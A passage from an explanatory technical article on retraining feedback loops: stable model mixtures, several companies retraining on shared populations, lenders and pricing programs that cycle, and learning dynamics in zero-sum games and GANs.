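| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | full | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | empty | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | full | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 3/5 | empty | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | full | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 4/7 | empty | 0.33 |

When each version is trained on all past data, each new outcome moves the average less than the one before, so the forecasts approach ½ and the loss approaches ¼. Over 100 rounds, the versions have an average loss of 0.275, while a constant forecast of ½ would have scored 0.25. The gap of about 0.025 is within the general bound, which for this problem is (ln T + 1)/T after T rounds, or 0.056 after 100.

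Although the app's parameters settle, the car park is still full in every odd round and empty in every even one, however long the app runs. The app ends up forecasting a chance of about one half that the car park will be full each day, even though the outcome is certain once the forecast is out. It can't achieve a lower average loss, because every forecast has a loss of at least ¼.

A short memory gives a different result. If the app trains on only the last two rounds, as in the method of Khorsandi and colleagues, the forecasts eventually repeat ½, ½, 1, and the average loss is ½. Their convergence theorem does not apply here because it requires similar models to produce similar data.

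Keeping all the data has a drawback when the world changes for other reasons, as traffic did during the lockdowns of 2020. Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to data that depend on the whole history of earlier models, but the extended theorem guarantees only that no fixed model would have done better on the data already recorded. If the company then deployed a random mixture of its old versions, people might react differently than they did the first time.

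### How many deployments it takes

Releasing a new model is often harder than collecting data. In their follow-up paper, Farina and Perdomo give the example of a large social media platform that gathers hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. With low-regret learning, halving the gap takes roughly twice as many deployments, or four times as many under the weaker guarantee for gradient descent. Ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, their new method needs about d log(1/ε) deployments to reduce the gap to ε, where d is the number of parameters. Halving the gap therefore adds only a number of deployments roughly proportional to d.

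The method searches for rivals that could beat every version deployed so far. It deploys a model from the middle of the remaining region, collects a batch of data and measures the slope of the loss at that model to find the side on which the loss rises. Every rival on that side does worse than the deployed model on these data, so the method discards that side and continues with the rest. Eventually the region is so small that no rival can beat all the deployed models by more than a small margin. The minimax theorem, a classic result in game theory, then guarantees that the deployed models can be weighted so that no rival beats them by more than that margin on average. Computing the weights requires no further deployments.

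With a single parameter, this method repeatedly halves the search range. The car park app first deploys ½. The car park fills, so every forecast below ½ would have been worse, and the search narrows to between ½ and 1. The app then deploys ¾, the car park stays empty, and the search narrows to between ½ and ¾. The eighth deployment is ½ + 1/256. An equal mixture of that forecast and ½ has a gap of about 0.002. Retraining on all past data, with equal weight on every version, needs about 1,650 versions to reach the same gap.

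The follow-up also proves that, for small gaps (ε below about 1/d), no method can do much better in the worst case. Any method, including a randomised one, needs at least on the order of

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{2}},\; d\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

deployments on some problems. The proof constructs a loop in which each deployment reveals the height and slope of an unknown convex function at one point and nothing more. The average of the models in a stable mixture would then be close to the function's minimum, so known limits on how fast anyone can find a minimum also apply to deployments.

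The method is most useful for small models because the number of deployments it needs grows with d, the number of parameters. With a million parameters, even one deployment per parameter would be far too many. The guarantee for gradient descent depends on the size of the slopes and the range of the parameters but not directly on their number, so gradient descent can need fewer deployments when a rough answer is enough.

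### When one model can replace the mixture

Farina and Perdomo show that if the ratio is at most 1, a company can replace the mixture with a single model by averaging the models' parameters, weighting each model as in the mixture. The single model is stable to within the same ε. For this to work, the mixture has to meet a slightly stricter condition, stated in terms of slopes, and their method produces mixtures that meet it when each batch of data is large enough.

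The difficulty in the proof is that the averaged model produces its own data, which may differ from the mixture's. The possible harm from this difference grows with εβ, the sensitivity of the data times the smoothness of the loss (here ε is the sensitivity, not the gap). The benefit of averaging grows with γ, the curvature of the loss, and is at least as large as the harm when εβ/γ is 1 or less. The number of deployments does not grow as this ratio approaches 1, whereas plain retraining can become extremely slow.

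The car park example shows why averaging fails when the outcome jumps. The average of 0.49 and 0.51 is ½, and an app that always forecasts ½ gets the same outcome every day. Its loss is ¼, while a model that forecast that outcome would have zero loss on the same data. The gap between the two losses rises from 0.01 to 0.25.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem holds for any distribution map but not for every loss. Farina and Perdomo construct a case in which the outcome always equals the forecast and the loss is lower the further a prediction is from the outcome. Every version then has a loss of 1 on its own data, while at least one of the predictions 0 and 1 would have a loss of ¾ or less on the data from any mixture, so the gap is never below ¼. Real losses do not reward error in this way, but a neural network's loss is also not convex in its weights, so the guarantee does not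 automatically cover it. Even with a convex loss, a gap of exactly zero may be impossible. In the car park example, the gap can be made arbitrarily small but never zero.

The guarantee covers only average loss, so individual versions can be bad and each one still needs testing. After 100 rounds of training on all past data, the car park mixture still contains the first two forecasts, 0 and 1, so on one day in 50 the app would show drivers a forecast that turned out completely wrong. A hospital's mixture could include a version that badly misjudges one group of patients if the other versions keep the average low.

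A stable mixture can also be far from optimal, since it only has to beat rivals on data that it produced itself. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier examples in which stable solutions have the highest possible loss. This also happens in a variant of the biased coin from Perdomo and colleagues, where the coin lands heads with probability 0.1 + 0.8p and p is the published forecast. The only stable forecast is 0.5, with an expected squared error of 0.25, and every other forecast does better. Publishing a forecast of 1 makes the coin land heads 90 percent of the time and cuts the error to 0.1. The ratio here is 0.8, so plain retraining converges to 0.5, the worst forecast available.

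## Several companies retraining on the same population

A loop that settles when one company runs it alone can stop settling once other companies retrain on the same people. Suppose several navigation apps forecast the travel time on one road. Each minute an app's forecast is above 60 shortens the trip by 0.3 minutes, and each minute below 60 lengthens it by the same amount. With a single app, b is −0.3, and a first forecast of 64 minutes leads to a trip of 58.8 minutes, then 60.36, with later trips getting closer to 60. If four such apps retrain at the same time and all forecast 64, the trip takes 55.2 minutes. They then all forecast 55.2, and the trip takes 65.76. Each miss is 1.2 times as large as the last, although each app has the same weak influence as before.

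With three apps, the factor would be 0.9 and the misses would shrink. The fourth app stops them from shrinking only if it adds to the apps' combined influence on traffic, for example by reaching drivers who used no app before. If it takes users from the other three, the combined influence may stay the same.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, give a general rule for companies that refit fully every round. For each pair of companies they define

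$$\Gamma_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{\mu_i}$$

Here a_ij is an upper bound on how much a change in company j's model can change the slope of company i's loss, and μ_i is the curvature of company i's loss. The ratio a_ij/μ_i therefore limits how far company j can move company i's next model. Retraining converges to a single set of stable models if the matrix of these ratios has a spectral radius below 1. The spectral radius is the long-run factor by which a disturbance is multiplied each round when the feedback is at its strongest. With one company, it equals the sensitivity ratio in the single-model theorem. For the four apps, every entry in the matrix is 0.3 and the spectral radius is 1.2.

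The rule also depends on who affects whom. Suppose four companies form a ring and each affects only the next, with strength 0.8. The spectral radius is 0.8, so retraining converges. An earlier test, which combined all the entries into one number, would give 1.6 and so would not guarantee convergence.

Mahrous and Di Pietro show that no general guarantee is possible when the spectral radius is above 1, but this does not prove that a particular loop will fail. They construct systems with a spectral radius slightly above 1 in which noise in the data obscures where the stable models are, and every learning method keeps losing at a steady rate for a long time. Pooling the companies' data would not help in these systems.

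### Many cautious forecasters

Smaller training steps stopped the swings in Hardt's linear loop with one self-defeating model. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, show that with many companies, any fixed step can turn out to be too large. In their model, n companies forecast the same outcome y:

$$y = \Big(\theta^0 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\,\theta^i\Big)\cdot x + \text{noise}$$

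The list x contains features, such as economic indicators, and θ^i contains the weights that company i puts on them, so its forecast is θ^i · x. The outcome would follow the weights θ⁰ if nobody published a forecast. The positive number λ_i is company i's influence. If the companies are hedge funds forecasting a price, λ_i could be the capital that fund i trades with. The minus sign makes the forecasts self-defeating. When all companies deploy the same model, their total influence L, the sum of the λ_i, acts like a feedback coefficient of −L.

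Each company's weights are non-negative and add up to 1. After every round, the company adjusts them by a method called exponentiated gradient:

$$\theta^i_{t+1,k} = \frac{\theta^i_{t,k}\,e^{-\eta g^i_k}}{\sum_l \theta^i_{t,l}\,e^{-\eta g^i_l}}$$

The slope g_k measures how much the company's expected squared error, on the data that all the companies' current models produced, would rise if it put more weight on feature k. The company shifts weight from features with a high slope to the others, and the step size η sets how fast.

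Piliouras and Yu prove that this process settles if the steps are small enough for the companies' given influences on the population. The companies can start from different models and use different step sizes, as long as every weight starts above zero and a few technical conditions hold. When the steps are very small, the models follow a nearly continuous path, and one shared quantity keeps falling along it until it reaches its minimum at the stable models.

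Their chaos theorem reverses the order. Fix any step size, however small, and there is a level of total influence beyond which the system is chaotic. They call this level a carrying capacity. The theorem covers two features and a common step size, and the proof follows companies that all start from the same model. One number p, the weight on the first feature, then describes every company:

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{p_t}{p_t + (1-p_t)\,e^{\alpha(p_t-\beta)}}$$

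The stable weight is β. Because α is proportional to η(1 + L), extra influence has the same effect on this rule as a larger step.

In the paper's numerical example, the features are independent with variances 3 and 7, so β = 0.7 and α = 20η(1 + L). The step is 0.05 and p starts at 0.2. Piliouras and Yu report chaotic behaviour at L = 14. The table adds other values and assumes every company has an influence of 1, so L is the number of companies.

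| Companies | Weight on the first feature, round by round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.200, 0.957, 0.689, 0.710, 0.691, 0.708 … | settles at 0.7 |
| 9 | 0.200, 0.974, 0.706, 0.693, 0.707, 0.692 … | swings grow into a two-step cycle, 0.573 and 0.827 |
| 14 | 0.200, 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985, 0.472 … | irregular swings |
| 19 | 0.200, 1.000, 0.932, 0.117, 1.000, 0.974 … | approaches a three-step cycle |

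Each company's step size of 0.05 is cautious for a company on its own, which could take steps almost five times as large and still settle. But adding a ninth company makes a stable market cycle. To keep 14 companies stable, all of them would have to cut their steps to below about 0.032, and that limit depends on their total influence, which no company can work out from its own model.

With 14 companies, small differences in the starting weight grow. Changing it from 0.200 to 0.201 changes the weight after 19 rounds from 0.30 to 0.56. The runs in the paper stayed chaotic when the companies estimated their slopes from small random samples, and the squared error also fluctuated chaotically.

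Although p keeps swinging, its average over time stays close to 0.7. Each round, the update rule changes the logarithm of p/(1 − p) by −α(p − 0.7). Because that logarithm stays within limits, deviations above and below 0.7 must cancel in the long run. The first 19 versions average 0.698. As in the two-road game, the swings still do harm, raising the average squared error 36 percent above its level at the stable weight.

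The theorem uses a definition of chaos named after the mathematicians Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke. A system is Li-Yorke chaotic if it has an uncountable set of starting points such that any two sequences starting from different points in the set come arbitrarily close to each other infinitely often, but also move apart infinitely often by a distance that does not shrink to zero. Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that a continuous rule on an interval is chaotic in this sense if it has an orbit that repeats every three steps. Such a rule also has cycles of every other length. Piliouras and Yu therefore only had to show that a three-step orbit exists once L is large enough.

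A system can meet this definition even if the tangled starting points are rare. With 19 companies, the system is formally chaotic because it has an orbit that repeats every three steps, through about 0.129, 0.9999 and 0.971. But that orbit also attracts nearby starting points, and the sequence in the table approaches it, so an observer would see a regular cycle. The theorem shows that not every starting point leads to convergence, but it does not show that a typical sequence of versions is unpredictable.

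Companies might adjust the size of their steps based on past results. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023), in *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates*, studied the same rule for p in a model of drivers choosing between two roads. Their learners take large steps when the roads have been about equally good on average, and smaller steps when one has clearly been better. They proved that chaos persists in large populations. Irregular swings even out the averages, so this method can keep the steps large when smaller ones would help.

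Farina and Perdomo extend their result on stable mixtures to several companies, again without assuming that the data change smoothly. Low-regret learning produces a mixture over past rounds of the companies' joint deployments. To use it, the companies would have to together redeploy their models from the same randomly drawn round, which competitors are unlikely to do.

### Lenders that see only their own applicants

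Companies can also affect each other by changing whose data each one receives. Shekhtman and Dean (2024), in *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting*, model services such as small online lenders. Applicants cannot change their own data, but they can choose the lender most likely to approve them, and a lender learns nothing about people who go elsewhere.

Their main example has two lenders and five applicants. Each applicant is described by two numbers, which we can call income and repayment record, and each number is either 1 (high or good) or −1 (low or poor). Two applicants have a high income and a good record, and would repay. The other three would not repay. One has a high income but a poor record, one has a low income but a good record, and one has a low income and a poor record.

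Lender A begins by approving anyone with a high income, and lender B anyone with a good repayment record. The two good applicants split their business between the lenders, and each lender also attracts one bad applicant. When lender A retrains, all its customers have high incomes, so only the repayment record separates those who repaid from the one who did not. Among the models that fit perfectly, lender A picks the one with the smallest weights, which approves people on their record alone. Lender B switches to income for the same reason. The two bad applicants then switch lenders, the next retraining restores the original models, and the cycle repeats forever.

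Approving only the applicants whose income and record add up to more than 1 would be a perfect rule throughout. Neither lender finds it, because neither ever trains on both kinds of bad applicant at once.

Shekhtman and Dean fix this by giving the lenders a memory. Let A^t record how much each applicant uses each lender in round t. The lenders then weight their training data by

$$M^t = \frac{A^t + p\,M^{t-1}}{1+p}$$

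With p = 0 only the newest customers count, and with p = 0.5 the newest round gets two thirds of the weight. In the example, each lender has seen both kinds of bad applicant after two rounds. The smallest-weight model that rejects both is the perfect rule, which also rejects the fifth applicant, whom neither lender has seen.

Memory helped the car park app by averaging contradictory outcomes, but it helps the lenders by supplying missing cases, and any p above zero is enough. If a perfect classifier exists, the best fit makes no mistake on anyone with positive weight, so a lender never misjudges an applicant it has already seen. There are finitely many pairs of lenders and applicants, so lenders eventually stop meeting new applicants. From then on, every lender judges its own customers correctly and no bad applicant finds a lender. The theorem doesn't guarantee fixed market shares, because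 good applicants may keep moving between lenders.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- Applicants know every lender's model and use only lenders that approve them.
- A lender's loss falls as a good applicant's benefit from the model rises, and grows as a bad applicant's benefit rises.
- Some model in the lenders' range classifies the whole population perfectly.
- A lender keeps its current model when a new one would bring no improvement. Otherwise a lender with only good customers could switch to an equally good fit that approves bad applicants it has not seen.

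The existence of a perfect classifier is the hardest assumption to defend for credit, because two people with identical records may differ in whether they repay. When they do, no model can get every case right, and a small weight on an old case no longer forces the model to classify it correctly. With p = 0.5, a case last seen ten rounds ago has about a hundred-thousandth of the total weight, which is too little to influence which errors the model makes.

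Shekhtman and Dean also ran simulations on real data about banknotes, each described by four numbers computed from an image. Five simulated banks tried to reject forgeries, and whoever held a note chose a bank that would accept it. Each bank started with one genuine and one forged note. Without memory, the banks changed in complicated ways until the tenth step. After that, two kept oscillating, while the other three no longer received forgeries and had stopped updating. With memory, the system settled after four steps, and all five banks rejected every forgery. The number of banks that oscillated varied with the random start.

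A larger simulation used 10,000 synthetic applications for bank accounts, some of them fraudulent. It oscillated without memory, but when memory was added it stopped changing after the seventh round. However, the researchers had first removed the cases that a simple classifier got wrong, so that a perfect classifier would exist. The simulation therefore does not show how memory performs when no classifier can perfectly separate fraudulent applications from legitimate ones.

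### Sellers that take turns setting prices

A similar problem arises when competing pricing programs each learn from sales that depend on the other program. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two sellers of the same product who take turns setting a price between 0 and 1. Production costs nothing, and buyers go to the cheaper seller. At a market price of p, buyers purchase 1 − p units in total, and the sellers split the sales if their prices are equal. The sellers' combined profit is highest at a price of 0.5.

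Both use Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error. Each seller keeps a table Q(p, s) with the estimated long-run profit from charging p when the rival's price is s. After each trial it updates one entry:

$$Q(p,s) \leftarrow 0.7\,Q(p,s) + 0.3\,\big[\pi + 0.95\,\pi' + 0.95^2 \max_{p'} Q(p',s')\big]$$

π is the immediate profit, π′ is the profit in the next period, after the rival has responded with price s′, and the last term estimates profit in all later periods. At first the sellers choose prices at random. The chance of a random price falls to 0.1 percent halfway through the 500,000 periods and to one in a million at the end.

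Klein ran this 1,000 times with seven possible prices. In 667 runs, the sellers ended at a fixed price from which neither could profitably deviate, and in 241 of those the price was 0.5. The remaining runs generally ended in cycles. With 25 possible prices, almost no run reached such an equilibrium, and the typical result was a cycle. When the possible prices are closer together, a seller gives up less money to undercut its rival. In a cycle, the sellers undercut each other in small steps until one raises its price sharply, and then the decline starts again. Within a run, the same seller always raises the price, and the other profits without bearing the cost. Average prices stay above the competitive level.

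These cycles differ from the ones among forecasters and lenders because the models have almost stopped changing by the time Klein measures the prices. The prices cycle because two fixed tables respond to each other. An auditor who compared successive versions of either program would find no difference, even as the price customers pay rises and falls.

Two shops that each changed their price once an hour would need more than 28 years to get through half a million periods. *Artificial Collusion* objects that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales that do not matter to a firm. Klein answers that firms could train their programs in a simulated market first. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) adds that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set real prices. Klein's simulated market is also unusually steady. In *Collusion and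 Artificial Intelligence*, Ballestero added uncertainty to Klein's model and found that fixed prices and cycles survived moderate amounts, but that price wars replaced both when the uncertainty was large.

### Price cycles in real markets

Real pricing software occasionally produces cycles. In the e-commerce data used in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, merchants who adopted automatic repricing tools cut their prices by about 17 percent on average, and market prices fell by almost 10 percent. To escape these price wars, the companies that sell the tools developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a merchant's price in the hope that competitors will follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, these strategies eventually raised market prices by 11.4 percent, and prices moved in cycles like those in Klein's simulation. But cycling was relatively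 rare, even among products with at least one merchant using a repricing tool.

This is good evidence that interacting programs can make prices cycle, but not that a retraining loop can, because people designed the resetting strategies and no program had to learn them from its own sales data. Klein also cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which describes something closer to learning. Where two competing stations both adopted pricing software, margins gradually rose by 28 percent on average. The gradual rise is consistent with programs learning to keep prices high, but it doesn't show whether successive versions of the programs cycle.

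The cause of a price cycle matters to competition authorities. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) argues that cycles with high average prices are evidence that the designers jointly chose their programs' learning settings, since settings chosen independently would not suit cycles. The resetting strategies could also explain a cycle. A merchant can buy one without agreeing to anything with a competitor, so a cycle alone does not establish collusion.

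### What one participant's data reveal

A company that sees only its own forecasts and the outcomes may misjudge its influence. In the example with four apps, the forecasts run 64, 55.2 and 65.76, and the ratio of successive changes is −1.2. A company that took this ratio for its own app's effect would overestimate that effect fourfold. A regulator who varied one app's forecast while the other three stayed fixed would measure −0.3, which is correct for that app, but could wrongly conclude from it that the loop will settle. Predicting the joint loop requires knowing how all four apps respond together.

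Mahrous and Di Pietro explain why this is difficult to measure. Each entry of their matrix describes how one company's training would change if another company deployed a different model, and past data may not contain that case. An event that changes every app's data at once, such as a snowstorm, can also look like influence between companies.

The proposed remedy is a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, which raises the curvature μ_i of a company's loss. If all four apps add a penalty half as strong as the existing curvature, the spectral radius falls from 1.2 to 0.8. If only one app adds a penalty, even one twice that strong, it falls only to 1.05. The penalty also changes which models the loop settles on, so a company that adopts it alone may lose accuracy without making the market stable.

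The result of an audit depends on which lender the auditor picks. In the banknote simulation without memory, three of the five banks had stopped updating. An auditor of any of those three would have reported a settled model while forgeries kept moving between the other two. In the example with two lenders, each new model correctly classifies all of its lender's latest customers. Its mistakes appear only when the next applicants arrive from the other lender.

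Pricing programs are easier to examine than human managers because an auditor can run them under chosen conditions. In the runs that had settled at a price of 0.5, Klein forced one seller to cut its price. The rival responded, starting a short price war that cost the first seller more than it had gained from the cut, and then the price returned to 0.5. This test shows how the sellers sustain the high price, but an auditor needs both programs to run it. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* describes a proposed alternative that certifies whether one seller's own behaviour is competitive. The certificate can help an auditor decide whether a firm has broken a rule, but it does not show how prices will move when that firm's program competes with another.

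A case Klein mentions illustrates the difference. In 2011, one seller on Amazon priced a biology textbook 25 percent above its competitor every day, while the competitor's program matched the seller's price. Against a rival who always charged $50, the first program would have stayed at $62.50 and the second at $50. Together they raised the price to as much as $23 million.

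## Two learners with opposed goals

The two Amazon booksellers could both have gained from a higher price. A bank and the fraudsters its filter is meant to stop have no such common interest, because each side's gain is the other's loss. This opposition can keep both sides changing forever, even if each adjusts smoothly and in small steps.

Consider an invented bank whose fraudsters have two tactics, many small payments or one large one. The bank cannot check everything, so its filter splits the checks between the two. Let y be the share of checks on small payments minus the share on large ones, and let x be the same difference for the fraudsters' choice of tactic. Both lie between −1 and 1. If the bank wins a point whenever a check matches the tactic and loses one whenever it does not, its expected score is

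$$f(x,y)=xy$$

The filter tries to raise f and the fraudsters try to lower it. Game theorists call this game matching pennies, after a version in which two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where the filter and the fraudsters each split evenly between their two options and neither could do better by changing alone.

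Away from that point, each side keeps adjusting to the other. While fraudsters favour small payments, the filter shifts its checks towards them. Once it checks small payments more than large ones, the fraudsters start switching to large ones. The filter follows, but by the time it mostly checks large payments, the fraudsters are moving back to small ones.

A distribution map always assigns the same data to a given model, so it cannot describe this loop. Here, a filter that splits its checks evenly may receive mostly small payments or mostly large ones, depending on what the fraudsters were doing before.

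### Circles and spirals

If each side continuously adjusts its strategy in the direction that helps it most, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x. The squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x), which is zero, so play moves around a circle. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) shows that these are the equations of a weight on a frictionless spring. One side's strategy corresponds to the weight's position, the other's to its momentum, and the distance from equilibrium to the energy.

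Software retrains in steps. With a step size of 0.1, and both sides moving at once, the update is

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-0.1\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+0.1\,x_t$$

A full turn takes about 63 steps. Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √1.01, so the distance grows about 1.64-fold in 100 steps. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) explain this growth in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*. The continuous path is a circle, but each step follows the tangent and lands slightly outside it.

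Smaller steps made Hardt's linear loop settle, but here they only slow the outward spiral. The distance from the centre grows 37 percent per turn at a step size of 0.1, and 3 percent at 0.01. In the bank example, neither side can put more than all its weight on one tactic, so the spiral widens towards those limits.

The order of moves matters more. Suppose the fraudsters move first and the filter responds to their new mix, as it would if the bank retrained on the latest fraud. Bailey and colleagues show that such alternating steps preserve a slightly different quantity, here x² + y² − 0.1xy. From a starting distance of 1, play stays between about 0.976 and 1.026 from equilibrium. It never exactly repeats, because a full turn around the equilibrium takes an irrational number of steps (about 62.8), but it keeps returning close to its start. Play also stays bounded and keeps returning close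 to its start for any other step size below 2.

### Why the play keeps returning

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, proved a much more general result about regularized learning. In this family of methods, each player i keeps a running score for every option and chooses the mix

$$p_i(t)=\arg\max_{p}\;\{\langle s_i(t),p\rangle-h_i(p)\}$$

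Here s_i(t) lists what each option would have earned so far against the opponent's actual play, ⟨s_i, p⟩ is the average score under the mix p, and h_i is a penalty that usually discourages putting everything on one option. Different penalties give different methods, including gradient descent and multiplicative weights, whose continuous form biologists call replicator dynamics.

The theorem concerns two players in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. The game must have an interior equilibrium, meaning one in which both players use all their options. If both players learn continuously by methods of this kind, even if their penalties differ, then from almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. This property is called Poincaré recurrence.

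The proof needs two facts. The first is that learning preserves the volume of any small cloud of starting points, where each point is a possible set of scores. This holds because a player's scores change at a rate that depends only on the opponent's current mix. The cloud can stretch in one direction and narrow in another, but it cannot shrink to a point.

The other fact is that play stays within bounds. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that the following quantity is constant, where p_i* is player i's equilibrium mix:

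$$G=\sum_i\Big[\max_p\{\langle s_i,p\rangle-h_i(p)\}-\langle s_i,p_i^*\rangle\Big]$$

In the continuous xy game, the corresponding quantity is half the squared distance from equilibrium. In general, G changes at a rate equal to the players' total current earnings minus the sum of what each would earn by switching to its equilibrium mix. The current earnings add up to zero because the game is zero-sum. The equilibrium mixes' earnings also add up to zero, because a player facing an interior equilibrium mix gets the same payoff from every option, so G stays constant. Raw scores can still grow without limit, so the proof tracks the differences between a player's scores, which stay bounded when G is constant.

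Recurrence then follows from a counting argument. After each time unit, the cloud occupies a region of the same volume. All these regions lie in a bounded space, so at least two must overlap. If the regions at times 5 and 12 overlap, for example, running both back by five units shows that the cloud at time 7 overlaps its starting position. The same argument works for any cloud, however small.

If some option is never worth using, G falls until the players abandon that option, and the game continues with the rest. Play converges to a single point only if the game has a unique equilibrium in which each player uses just one option. A fraud tactic that is never worth using would therefore disappear, but play would keep cycling among the others.

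### Why the average settles

In the xy game, the average can be read off from the updates. The fraudsters' position changes by −0.1y at every step, so after T steps the filter's average position is

$$\bar y=\frac{x_0-x_T}{0.1\,T}$$

As long as x stays bounded, the gap between this average and its equilibrium value of zero shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The filter's lean towards small payments in one half of each cycle cancels its lean towards large ones in the other half, but its current position keeps circling.

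Low regret gives the same result in any two-player zero-sum game. Let v be the bank's average score over all rounds. If the fraudsters have low regret, no fixed tactic would have held the bank's average much below v. The score is linear in each side's mix, so the bank's average score against a tactic over all past filters equals the average filter's score against that tactic. The average filter therefore guarantees the bank almost v. If the bank also has low regret, the same argument shows that the fraudsters' average mix keeps the bank from scoring much more than v, so the two averages are close to an equilibrium.

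With simultaneous steps of fixed size in the unbounded xy game, x_T grows exponentially, so the average eventually swings outwards too. The standard guarantee is that the average comes within roughly 1/√T of equilibrium if both players are kept within bounds and the step size is about 1/√T. Alternating steps can improve on that rate. *On the $O(1/T)$ Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) gives a method that halves the step size whenever a running measure of error gets too large, and returns the average of all versions.

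A longer memory steadied the car park app, but it does not stop the circling by itself. The app averaged its past results, whereas regularized learning adds them up while the penalty stays the same, so recent play keeps its influence.

The bank would see the difference between average and current play in its results. If play circles at a distance of 0.6 from the center, the filter's checks match the fraudsters' tactic half the time on average, but the rate swings between 41 and 59 percent twice in each full circle.

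### Generative adversarial networks

AI developers encountered this problem in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A generator network produces artificial images, and a discriminator network classifies images as real or artificial. The two are trained against each other in the hope that they reach an equilibrium where the artificial images have the same distribution as the real ones.

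In practice, GANs often failed to converge. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) calls this the largest problem facing GANs and describes how the two networks can "repeatedly undo each others' progress without arriving anywhere useful". In one toy example, the data formed several clusters, but the generator produced only one cluster at a time and moved to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject it.

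Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the problem to two parameters. All the real data sit at zero, the generator outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator is a straight line with slope ψ. Near the equilibrium, this behaves like the xy game. When θ is positive, the discriminator tilts to push it back toward zero. The tilt keeps growing until θ reaches zero, so it is steepest when the generator matches the data, and it pushes θ past zero. Mescheder and colleagues proved that simultaneous steps move away from the equilibrium at every step size, and in their simulations alternating steps circled it.

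GANs are good evidence that large networks with opposed goals can have trouble settling. However, their training is more complicated than the xy game, and not every failure is a rotation. GAN training also happens before deployment, on one developer's computers, so it is not a retraining loop in the full sense.

### Ways to damp the rotation

One remedy is for each side to extrapolate. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, replaced the latest slope with a guess at the next one, assuming that the last change would repeat:

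$$x_{t+1}=x_t-h(2y_t-y_{t-1}),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+h(2x_t-x_{t-1})$$

This is an "optimistic" step. If the share of fraud in small payments fell from 60 to 55 percent, an optimistic filter would train as if the share were already 50 percent. The related extragradient method takes a trial step, measures the slope there, goes back, and takes the real step with that slope. Both methods use an estimate of the opponent's next position, so their steps cut inside the circle instead of following the tangent.

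Another remedy is to add curvature with the kind of penalty that damped Hardt's linear loop. The penalty acts like friction on the spring. The table shows each method's distance from equilibrium, starting from 1 with a step size of 0.1.

| Method | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 | 12.0 |
| Alternating | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Optimistic | 0.61 | 0.080 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 | 0.083 |
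| Simultaneous, with penalties 0.05x² and 0.05y² | 0.61 | 0.083 |

The last two rows agree exactly because the extragradient step on xy gives x − hy − h²x, and a penalty of (h/2)x² would add the same −h²x term. In this game, then, looking ahead damps the motion just as the penalty does. Unlike looking ahead, a penalty can move the equilibrium, but here it does not because both the penalty and the equilibrium are centred on zero. If the equilibrium were at x = y = 1, the same penalties would move it to about (1.09, 0.89).

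Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the latest version converges under optimistic steps when the payoff is linear in each side's parameters, as in xy. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to a broad class of games with any number of players. Under a mild condition on the game, and with small enough steps, the distance from equilibrium (in a suitable measure) after t rounds is at most a constant multiple of e^(−γh²t), where h is the step size and γ depends on the game. A step a tenth as large may therefore need a hundred times as many rounds. The paper also proves that in a subclass of these games, learning without extrapolation moves away from equilibrium at a geometric rate.

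Averaging damps the rotation differently, by cancelling opposite phases. Daskalakis and colleagues consider averaging a neural network's weights impractical, because the argument for averaging depends on the loss having a shape that it lacks in deep networks. The bank could instead average by keeping its past filters and choosing one at random for each payment, but it would then have to store and run many versions.

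Different gradient penalties have different effects on cycling in GANs. Daskalakis and colleagues tested a penalty that pulls the discriminator's slope towards one, so the discriminator keeps pushing the generator even when the generator is already right. In a small example, this penalty narrowed the cycle but did not end it. Mescheder and colleagues recommend penalties that pull the slope towards zero, its value at equilibrium, and proved that these make training converge near the equilibrium.

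A guarantee of convergence near the equilibrium may not help a system that starts far from it. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, trained small networks on a dataset with 1,000 kinds of image. With a zero-centred penalty on real images only, training quickly diverged, despite the theoretical guarantee of convergence near the equilibrium. Adding the same penalty on generated images made training stable. Stability did not ensure full coverage of the data, however. With both penalties, a standard GAN produced only 693 of the 1,000 kinds, while one with a modified loss produced all of them.

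### From matching pennies to real opponents

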